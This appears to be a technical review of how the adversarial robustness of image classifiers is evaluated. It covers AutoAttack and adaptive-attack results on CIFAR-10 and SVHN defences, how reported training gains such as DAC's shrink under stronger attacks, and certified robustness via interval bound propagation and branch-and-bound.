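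The table shows eight of the CIFAR-10 models. Each attack column gives the model's accuracy under that attack alone. The TRADES, level sets and k-winners-take-all models were tested at ε = 0.031, just below 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| "Free" training | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.64% | 43.44% | 51.95% | 41.47% |
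| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD training with early stopping | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Level sets (Atzmon and colleagues) | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
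| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The first four models lost 3 to 5 points, so their original evaluations somewhat overstated their robustness but were broadly right. Differences of that size can still change a comparison. Free training looked about as robust as PGD training under a 20-step attack, but under AutoAttack it is 2.6 points behind. The early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues is level with TRADES, which fits their argument that early stopping could match newer algorithms, although their network was larger.

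Feature scattering was reported to be more robust than all of these, but it was less robust than ordinary PGD training. APGD-CE alone would not have shown this, because the model's accuracy under that attack was still 64.42%.

Targeted APGD was the most reliable single attack, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best one on any model. Every other attack failed badly on at least one model, and the largest gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD-CE. For example, FAB found no adversarial examples for a model with the k-winners-take-all defence, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. This defence keeps only the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the image can abruptly change which outputs are kept, so gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples. Square, which doesn't use gradients, did better on this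 model than any gradient-based attack.

### Randomness and optimisation loops

Some defences add random noise whenever they classify an image. An adversarial example may then work on one run and fail on the next, and a gradient from a single run may point in an unhelpful direction. AutoAttack's separate version for these models averages 20 gradients at each step of APGD, and its Square attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. This version leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can make the model classify them correctly.

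Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack in nine tests of randomised defences. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven. One model's fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. However, the attack only estimates the average gradient from 20 samples, and a noisier defence may need many more.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 under this version of AutoAttack, for a randomised model that had no adversarial training. This result isn't comparable with the scores on the main public leaderboard, which are all lower, because the leaderboard uses the standard version and excludes randomised models.

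Other defences solve an optimisation problem for each image before classifying it. For example, they may adjust the image step by step to remove suspected adversarial noise. To compute the exact gradient, an attacker must differentiate through all those steps, which can take a lot of memory and time. An attack that ignores these steps uses the wrong gradient and may fail for that reason alone.

Diffusion purification has both difficulties, because it cleans the image with an image generator that repeatedly adds and removes random noise. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, have exposed weaknesses in this approach.

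### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

The leaderboard with these restrictions is RobustBench. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, require that a model meet three conditions:

1. Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
2. It gives the same output every time it receives the same image.
3. It doesn't run an optimisation loop when classifying.

RobustBench argues that defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. The rules let a standard test estimate robustness reasonably well without a new attack for every model. A randomised defence can still be robust, and some are provably so, but AutoAttack isn't a good way to measure their robustness.

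AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all three conditions. Croce and colleagues therefore accept results from adaptive attacks and rank models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

In a trained network, MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with that average. Within that range, changes to the image don't affect the result, so the gradient there is zero. The attack adapted to MeanSparse therefore runs the real network forwards but uses a smooth substitute for this operation when computing gradients.

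A neural ODE defence has a similar problem. It adds a block that computes its output by numerically solving a differential equation. Attackers got better results by making adversarial examples on the network it was built from and transferring them to the defended model. The table compares these models with their starting networks, using RobustBench scores for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Added component | Dataset | Starting network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
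|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every component appears to add 1 to 5 points of robustness under AutoAttack, but every modified network scores below the original under the adapted attack. A gain of a point or two under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of improved robustness if the new component also changes how gradients behave.

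More computation can also expose weaknesses. Running Square with 30 restarts and APGD-CE with one lowered the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all model from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### The best CIFAR-10 scores

The top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is a model by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. But the leaderboard doesn't include every model. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), all 98 robust models on this list date from 2018 to 2024.

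In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher score of 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy. Their model, which isn't on the leaderboard, is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. They trained it with TRADES on a mixture of real and synthetic images. The same architecture reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, and training for 10,000 epochs added 2.8 points. Wu and colleagues always tested the last checkpoint and still saw this gain, so robust overfitting apparently did little harm with that much synthetic data.

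These scores can't be used to rank training algorithms. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that RobustBench entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic data. Two entries with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture scored 57.61% without extra data and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images. The training methods also differed, but the 13-point gap is much larger than the gains from DAC or AWP.

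Small changes to the test also affect the scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ran three of the attacks on a quarter of the test images to save computation, and got scores about half a point above those on the leaderboard.

### Faster and stronger attacks

AutoAttack is slow on robust models because more images withstand the early attacks and go on to the later ones. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) estimates that testing Bartoldson and colleagues' top model takes about 115 hours on a single V100 graphics card. The paper proposes a faster attack that temporarily lets the perturbation exceed ε, so it can get past places where a search confined to the allowed box gets stuck.

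The attack works in blocks of 30 steps. With ε = 8/255, the first block runs as follows:

1. For ten steps, the limit is 12/255.
2. For the next ten, it is back at 8/255.
3. For one step, it drops to 4/255, which pulls the perturbation inwards and partly restarts the search.
4. For the last nine, it is 8/255 again.

The next block uses 10/255 and 6/255 instead of 12/255 and 4/255, and later blocks make still smaller changes. The attack always clips a candidate back to 8/255 before checking whether it causes an error, so its final adversarial examples stay within the original limit.

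Pan and colleagues tested 105 models from RobustBench. Their attack found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes on average. The difference in accuracy was usually small. On Bartoldson and colleagues' model, robust accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 73.59% under Pan and colleagues' attack. Without the relaxed limit, their attack also gave 73.71%, so the relaxation accounts for the difference.

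Chance explained only part of the improvement. On another CIFAR-10 model, the new attack succeeded on 18 images where AutoAttack had failed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed every time on ten of them.

Much of the speed-up comes from not running Square. The table shows the average number of passes per image on that second model, with each attack run separately:

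| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint relaxation | 104 | 62 | 67.55% |
| All of AutoAttack | 5,344 | 1,322 | 67.73% |
| APGD with DLR | 649 | 642 | 67.78% |
| FAB | 1,299 | 639 | 68.26% |
| APGD-CE | 378 | 378 | 70.36% |
| Square | 3,873 | 0 | 74.05% |

APGD with DLR came within 0.05 points of the full AutoAttack score. Even next to APGD with DLR alone, constraint relaxation needs about a sixth as many forward passes and a tenth as many backward passes.

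Square is mainly useful for guarding against gradient masking, and it may add nothing on ordinary adversarially trained models. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that neither FAB nor Square lowered the score left by APGD on its models. The paper follows a benchmark for fast adversarial training that runs constraint relaxation alongside AutoAttack. Running both makes sense because constraint relaxation depends on gradients and cannot replace an adapted attack. The MeanSparse model scored 72.08% under AutoAttack, 71.85% under constraint relaxation and 68.94% under the adapted attack.

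Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, take another approach to saving time, presented at ESANN 2026. They start APGD with cross-entropy, which gives strong gradients at first, and then switch to DLR. Their best version also spends the first few steps after the switch pushing the image away from the tenth-ranked class. These are the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10:

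| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Untargeted APGD with DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| The same, with the extra steps | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The best hybrid is seven times faster than targeted APGD and only 0.15 points weaker. It is useful for comparing many models during development, but targeted APGD is the safer choice for a final score.

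### Robustness at other limits

AutoAttack also tests only one value of ε at a time. Networks that do well at 8/255 may differ in how quickly they lose robustness at slightly larger limits. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead combines attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, so one set of attacks gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε. If the smallest perturbations found for four images are 3/255, 7/255, 10/255 and 14/255, robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 12/255.

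Scionis and colleagues found that rankings can depend heavily on the chosen limit. When they varied the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places. A model's rank under one norm is also a poor predictor of its rank under another. The model that ranked first on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations was in the bottom half for the other three norms they tested.

At the usual ℓ∞ limits, Scionis and colleagues' largest combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of 13 models that they hadn't used to design the combination, and robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher on average than under AutoAttack. For ℓ2 perturbations, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, and robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average. AutoAttack's ℓ2 scores may therefore overestimate robustness more than its ℓ∞ scores do. Scionis and colleagues can measure how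 far an attack is from the best result in their collection, but not how far that result is from the true minimum. Their collection also contains only gradient-based attacks, so it is unsuitable for models with masked gradients.

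## How much of the reported gains survives stronger attacks

The largest robustness gain reported for EDAC almost vanishes under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with and without EDAC. Under PGD-20, EDAC raised accuracy from 53.43% to 67.95%, and they singled out this gain of 14.52 points in the preprint as evidence that the method is effective. Under AutoAttack, the gain was 0.92 points. The table gives results for the best checkpoints and lists EDAC under its later name, DAC. The CW∞ attack is normally PGD with the logit margin as the loss instead of cross-entropy.

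| Attack | PGD training | With DAC | With penalty (DAC_Reg) | Gain from DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 53.43% | 67.95% | 65.96% | 14.52 |
| PGD-100 | 52.77% | 64.85% | 63.68% | 12.08 |
| CW∞ | 50.43% | 65.09% | 63.87% | 14.66 |
| AutoAttack | 49.50% | 50.42% | 49.95% | 0.92 |

On the DAC network, at least 14% of the test images therefore withstand 100 steps of PGD but not AutoAttack, compared with about 3% on the plain network.

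The last checkpoints show the same pattern, with gains of 13.61 points under PGD-20 and 0.62 under AutoAttack, so the choice of checkpoint didn't cause it. The penalty version has the same gap, which makes a misprint or an unusual training run unlikely. That version takes no separate certainty step, so the lower certainty itself is the more likely cause. But lower certainty can't produce the gap on its own, because DAC gained 3.42 points under PGD-20 and 2.21 under AutoAttack on the smaller PreActResNet-18 with the same data.

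### What could open the gap on SVHN

PGD converges more slowly on the DAC network than on the plain one, but this seems to explain only a small part of the DAC network's 17.5-point gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowers the DAC network's accuracy by 3.1 points, less than a fifth of that gap, and the plain network's by 0.7.

Low certainty could also weaken cross-entropy as an attack loss. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, the nearest wrong class has 0.8 and the other eight have 0. The attack's gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the nearest one gets only 22% of the weight and the other eight share the rest. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would raise the nearest class's share to 99.7%, although the gradient vanishes when logits are very large. However, CW∞ always pushes towards the nearest wrong class, whatever the scale of the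 logits, and the DAC network still scores 65.09% against it.

The nearest wrong class may not be the easiest to reach. Feature scattering, for example, looked robust under APGD with cross-entropy but not under targeted APGD.

Finally, gradients can mislead an attack even when the network has no rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable networks that keep about 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD, although other attacks can break them completely. A change to the training loss alone can cause this problem. GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives images unequal weights, looked strong under PGD, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that rescaling the logits before the attack exposed subtle gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness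 by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) later ran AutoAttack's components separately on a GAIRAT model. APGD with cross-entropy did little damage, while FAB, Square and APGD with the DLR loss each lowered accuracy much further.

The same breakdown by attack would show which explanation applies to DAC. Zhang and colleagues report only the combined AutoAttack score, but rerunning each attack separately on the saved network would take little compute.

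| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| PGD's step size or number of steps is unsuitable | APGD with cross-entropy alone lowers accuracy to about 50% |
| Low certainty spreads the gradient over many classes | PGD does so once the attacker multiplies the logits by a large constant |
| The nearest wrong class isn't the easiest to reach | Targeted APGD does so, but untargeted APGD with DLR doesn't |
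| The gradients are misleading | Square, or adversarial examples made on the plain network, fool many images that gradient attacks on the DAC network miss |

The most worrying outcome would be if Square lowered accuracy further after the gradient-based attacks had finished, because AutoAttack's own score of 50.42% might then be too high. Croce and colleagues built a warning into AutoAttack that appears if this drop exceeds 0.2 points.

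Two further checks for gradient masking need only ordinary attacks. The first is to raise ε. At half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a working attack should push accuracy down to guessing or below. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats a fall to zero at large ε as evidence against masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that PGD couldn't reduce the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, to zero even with no limit on the perturbation size. The second check compares accuracy under AutoAttack with accuracy under one-step FGSM. The gap was very large for both Adversarial Interpolation and feature scattering.

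The training attack on SVHN may have contributed. It took ten steps of 1/255, half the step size used on CIFAR-10, so it could move a pixel value by at most 10/255 within an allowed range 16/255 wide. A large network might learn to resist only the perturbations that such a short search finds. Retraining with steps of 2/255 would test this.

### MSI-HG on MNIST

Kim and Seo report a similar contrast on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small four-layer network and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are averages over five runs at the end of training, with standard deviations:

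| Attack | PGD training | MSI-HG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 54.24% ± 4.27 | 62.34% ± 3.33 | 8.10 |
| PGD-50-10 | 44.30% ± 4.60 | 44.51% ± 2.04 | 0.21 |

The second difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the data are consistent with a modest advantage for either method. At the best checkpoints, MSI-HG's lead under PGD-20 was even larger, at 11.6 points, but Kim and Seo found PGD-50-10 too computationally demanding to run throughout training.

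Both attacks use the same loss, so targeted classes and rescaled logits can't explain this gap. PGD-50-10 takes more steps and restarts from ten random points. Restarts can matter a lot when an attack's success depends on where it starts. If each start has a 20% chance of fooling the network on some image, a single attempt fails 80% of the time, but ten independent attempts all fail only 11% of the time. A network with many such images looks much more robust under a single attempt. Running 20 steps with ten restarts, and 50 steps with none, would show which change matters.

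MSI-HG may produce more of these images because it starts each training attack near the stored perturbation. The network is then trained on less varied attacks on each image and could remain vulnerable to perturbations reachable only from other starting points. This explanation is speculative, but training MSI-HG with fresh random starts would test it.

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowers the accuracy of both methods by only 0.5 to 0.6 points, so MSI-HG keeps its lead. But Kim and Seo report no AutoAttack results, and the 2.4-point lead on CIFAR-10 is small enough that it could disappear under that attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with PreActResNet-18, MART's best checkpoint led plain PGD training by 3.05 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.30 points under AutoAttack.

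### The gains that remain

The SVHN result for WideResNet-34 is an outlier among the comparisons of DAC with PGD training. These are the gains at the best checkpoints:

| Dataset | Network | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | 3.42 | 2.21 |
| SVHN | WideResNet-34 | 14.52 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 2.97 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34 | 2.62 | 1.39 |
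| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34 | 1.25 | 1.62 |

On CIFAR-10, 84% of the gain survives for the smaller network and 53% for the larger one. On CIFAR-100, DAC does better under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. Leaving out the outlier, the average gain is 2.0 points under PGD-20 and 1.6 under AutoAttack, so DAC doesn't generally work by fooling PGD. (ExGrad with a large radius is a different case, because its PGD and AutoAttack scores moved in opposite directions.)

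AutoAttack scores are upper bounds on true robustness, so the difference between two scores may not equal the true difference in robustness. Still, the best available estimate of DAC's gain is the one or two points measured under AutoAttack.

### Baselines that moved

That estimate also depends on how well the comparison methods were trained. For WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the TRADES and MART results changed substantially between the 2023 preprint and the published paper:

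| Best checkpoint | PGD-20, preprint | PGD-20, published | AutoAttack, preprint | AutoAttack, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.72% | 58.78% | 51.31% | 52.63% |
| TRADES with DAC | 55.86% | 60.96% | 52.42% | 53.99% |
| MART | 53.87% | 58.13% | 48.00% | 50.31% |
| MART with DAC | 55.57% | 59.31% | 49.92% | 51.48% |

(The main CIFAR-10 comparison therefore did change between versions, contrary to the earlier account of EDAC, whose AutoAttack figures for these two methods on WideResNet-34 are the preprint's.)

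The TRADES baseline rose by 5.1 points under PGD-20 between the preprint and the published version, while DAC's gain over that baseline stayed at about 2.2 points. For both TRADES and MART, and under both attacks, the published baselines without DAC are more robust than the preprint's networks with DAC, so better training of the baselines improved robustness at least as much as adding DAC did.

The TRADES and MART figures seem to have changed for different reasons. For TRADES, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 84.74% to 81.40% while robustness rose, as would happen with a heavier robustness penalty. For MART, every figure for the last checkpoint stayed the same, which suggests that the two versions took different "best" checkpoints from the same training run and that this choice alone moved the baseline by 4.3 points under PGD-20.

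### Other explanations for the gains

Zhang and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by their robustness on the test set. Both sides of each comparison benefit from this, so most of the bias should cancel out. The bias also can't explain the gains at the last checkpoint, which involves no selection and where DAC still beats PGD training under AutoAttack in all six settings.

It is harder to dismiss the concern that Zhang and colleagues chose the method's design by test results. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, the best checkpoint's accuracy under PGD-20 was 51.14% when DAC reduced confidence, 51.00% when it used entropy and 52.20% when it used the variance of the logits. They adopted variance because it scored highest. With confidence, the gain over PGD training would have been 1.9 points instead of 3.0. DAC also has a certainty step size to tune, which the baseline does not.

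The main tables also don't report the variation between runs. In the experiments that combine DAC with AWP, repeated runs varied by about 0.25 points under AutoAttack. If the main results vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. The CIFAR-10 gains are well above that, but the half-point gain on CIFAR-100 isn't. Results on SVHN may vary more, since Kim and Seo's PGD-trained networks varied by 0.8 points there, although they were smaller and trained at a lower limit. With that much variation, a gain of 0.92 points could easily be due to chance.

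DAC's extra computation could also contribute to its gains. The penalty version takes no longer than PGD training, so it is the fairest comparison by training time. Under AutoAttack, it gained 0.5 to 1.4 points at the best checkpoint in four of the six settings, made no difference in one and lost 7 points in the other. Reducing certainty can therefore help without extra computation, but not reliably.

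There is no equivalent test of whether PGD training would improve with twice the computation. More epochs would be a poor use of the extra computation because of robust overfitting, but more attack steps might help. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) fitted a model that predicts robustness from several training choices, including the number of attack steps. It lists synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters as the likely main drivers. The absence of attack steps from that list hints that extra computation alone doesn't explain DAC's gain, but the study covered at most ten steps.

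MSI-HG avoids the problems of extra computation and single runs, but its CIFAR-10 baseline was weak.

### Compared with data and larger models

Changing the network or the data usually has a larger effect than using DAC. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues, the fourth compares two RobustBench entries whose training methods also differed, and the last comes from Bartoldson and colleagues.

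| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add DAC to PGD training, PreActResNet-18 | 45.71% | 48.20% | 2.5 |
| Add DAC to PGD training, WideResNet-34 | 51.94% | 53.33% | 1.4 |
| Replace PreActResNet-18 with WideResNet-34, no DAC | 45.71% | 51.94% | 6.2 |
| Add 50 million synthetic images, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.61% | 70.69% | 13.1 |
| Rebalance network size and data at the same training cost | about 70.7% | 71.59% | 0.9 |

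Bartoldson and colleagues' result in the last row is the most interesting comparison for a method that needs extra computation. They used scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate robustness to network size and the amount of data, to make better use of the same amount of training computation as the previous record holder. The curves indicated that the earlier network was too large. Their network had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and was about a point more robust. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

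*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* concludes that robustness grows slowly with computation while electricity costs rise quickly. It also finds that the choice between the PGD and TRADES losses matters most without synthetic data. With synthetic data, such choices make less difference and network size matters more. DAC could also lose part of its advantage with synthetic data, especially because plentiful synthetic data already reduces robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues tested DAC only without such data.

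Croce and colleagues noted that the best RobustBench entries in 2021 for norm-limited perturbations were still variants of ordinary PGD adversarial training, improved with extra data, early stopping and weight averaging.

### An experiment to isolate the extra-gradient step

*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) covers two methods unrelated to extra-gradient training, but its design is a useful template. The researchers started from a simple loss that keeps images away from the decision boundary and added the components of a more complicated method one at a time. They held back 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and tested with AutoAttack. They left out the complicated method's weight averaging and 10 million synthetic images, which could have hidden the effect of the losses.

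The same approach would work for the extra-gradient step. Six versions of training on PreActResNet-18 would separate the main explanations:

| Version | Passes per iteration |
|---|---|
| 1. PGD training with a 10-step attack | 11 |
| 2. PGD training with a 21-step attack | 22 |
| 3. Trial step down the adversarial loss, new attack, update from the original weights | 22 |
| 4. The same, but update from the shifted weights | 22 |
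| 5. DAC | 22 |
| 6. DAC, but update from the original weights | 22 |

Version 3 applies the extra-gradient step to the weights. If it beats version 2, the step is a better use of computation than a longer attack. Version 4 takes two ordinary steps on the same batch, so comparing it with version 3 shows whether returning to the original weights matters. Version 6 tests Zhang and colleagues' explanation of DAC. If the benefit comes from less certain training examples, version 6 should do about as well as version 5. If version 6 does no better than version 2, the benefit comes from keeping the weights at a less certain point, much as a penalty would.

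Each version needs its own learning rate, because an extra-gradient step can make less progress than a plain step of the same size. Both the learning rate and the checkpoint should be chosen using held-out training images. The results should include the last checkpoint and the score for each attack in AutoAttack. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.25 points, five runs per version would give a standard error of about 0.16 points for a difference between versions, which is enough to detect a gain of half a point. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured, the 30 runs would take about nine days on one A100 graphics card, not counting the attacks used for testing.

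MSI-HG needs a separate comparison because it changes both the starting perturbations and the weight update. Combining fresh or stored starting perturbations with ordinary momentum, Nesterov momentum or MSI-HG's own weight update gives six versions, each using 11 passes. If Nesterov momentum with fresh perturbations matched MSI-HG, neither the stored perturbations nor the min-max theory would be needed to explain MSI-HG's lead.

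## Why certified robustness is a stronger guarantee

A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable on an image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust. A certificate proves that no change within the allowed limit alters the network's correct prediction. If each colour value can change by up to 8/255, one CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, allowed versions, even counting only whole brightness levels. An attack tests a few thousand of these at most, while a certificate covers them all.

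### How the three accuracies are ordered

Every image with a valid certificate is truly robust, and every truly robust image survives every attack. For the same images and the same limit ε, it follows that

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

Suppose a model still classifies 520 of 1,000 test images correctly under attack, and a verifier (a program that searches for proofs of robustness) certifies 350 of those. True robust accuracy is then between 35% and 52%, and the status of the other 170 images is unknown. If a stronger attack succeeds on 40 of these and a slower verifier certifies another 60, the range narrows to 41–48%.

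Certified accuracy can appear to exceed accuracy under attack when the two are measured on different images. For a network trained on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 32.30% accuracy under AutoAttack on the whole test set and 32.6% certified accuracy on the first 500 test images. On the whole test set, certified accuracy is 27.88%.

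New attacks can lower an empirical robustness score at any time. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, built an attack that uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of many input regions. Inside one region, finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is an easy convex problem. Solving it in every region would give the exact answer, but there are far too many, so the attack samples 400 or 500. They found that PGD and other standard attacks had overestimated ℓ2 robustness, sometimes by a large margin, even for networks trained to be provably robust. The certificates of those networks remained valid, because a certificate is a lower bound on robustness and an attack can only reduce the upper bound.

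### Why a better optimiser doesn't close the gap

Adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it may not reduce the worst case. If the attack finds a loss of 0.1 on an image whose true maximum loss is 2.5, training barely corrects the model on that image.

An extra-gradient method changes how the trainer searches for weights, but the loss is still computed on examples generated by an attack. Its convergence theorems, where they apply, don't prove that the network will resist every allowed perturbation of a particular test image. Even if the network's true robust accuracy were 70%, certifying that figure would still require proving robustness image by image.

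A verifier can't always produce that proof. De Palma trained a seven-layer network with ordinary PGD training at 8/255. It kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a modern verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified none of the first 500 test images. Melis and colleagues also couldn't certify any of the first ten images for their PGD-trained networks, even with 1,000 seconds per image. These networks may well be robust on many images, but the verifier can't prove it.

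Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the bound for an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so the image is certified. In the simplest version, a formula for the bound replaces the attack. Training then has no second player, so an extra-gradient step has no rotation to cancel.

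### Interval bound propagation

The formula comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. Consider an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a network with two hidden neurons:

$$a_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad a_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad m=\max(0,a_1)-\max(0,a_2)-0.5$$

Here m is the correct class's lead over the only other class, so the prediction is correct when m is positive. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

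| Quantity | Original image | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| a₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| max(0, a₁) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| max(0, a₂) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| m | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

IBP's lower bound on m is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, so IBP can't certify the image. But the true minimum of m is 0.1, so no attack within the limit can succeed. The bound is too low because IBP combines the lowest a₁, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the highest a₂, which needs x₁ = 0.6, and one pixel can't have both values. IBP certifies this image only for limits below 0.075, although the network is robust up to 0.15.

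For a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, whose inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, the output bounds are

$$Wc+b\ \pm\ |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice. But each layer adds slack, and in a deep network the slack multiplies. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that the IBP loss of an untrained PreActResNet-18, the network in many of the DAC experiments, was more than ten billion times that of the shallower networks common in certification research.

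### Tighter relaxations and complete verification

A tighter method keeps track of how a₂ depends on the pixels. Between a₂ = −0.1 and a₂ = 0.3, the function max(0, a₂) never rises above the straight line joining its two endpoints, which is 0.75(a₂ + 0.1). The other ReLU is always active, so it needs no approximation. Substituting the line gives

$$m\ \ge\ x_1+x_2-0.75\,(x_1-x_2+0.1)-0.5\ =\ 0.25x_1+1.75x_2-0.575$$

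The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it is 0.05. This is positive, so the image is certified. CROWN, a widely used verifier, passes linear bounds of this kind through the whole network.

Linear bounds can fail too. If the constant in m were −0.58 instead of −0.5, the bound would be −0.03 even though the true minimum is 0.02. A complete verifier resolves such cases by splitting them:

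1. If a₂ is positive or zero, then max(0, a₂) = a₂ and m = 2x₂ − 0.58, which is at least 0.02.
2. If a₂ is negative, then max(0, a₂) = 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.58, which is at least 0.12.

Both cases are positive, so the proof is complete. This strategy of bounding, then splitting whatever remains unresolved, is called branch-and-bound. Given enough time, it finds either a proof or an adversarial example. But each ReLU that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 20 of them can produce about a million cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so verifiers run with a time limit. If the verifier runs out of time on an image, that image counts as uncertified.

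Verification can take a lot of computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared certified training methods on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Verifying the selected networks took 1,311 hours for one method and 1,585 for another. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours and left the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy unchanged.

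Oddly, the loosest bounds are the best ones to train with. Melis and colleagues cite research suggesting that tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Current methods therefore train with IBP and verify afterwards with linear bounds and branch-and-bound. Most also mix in an attack. For example, MTL-IBP minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

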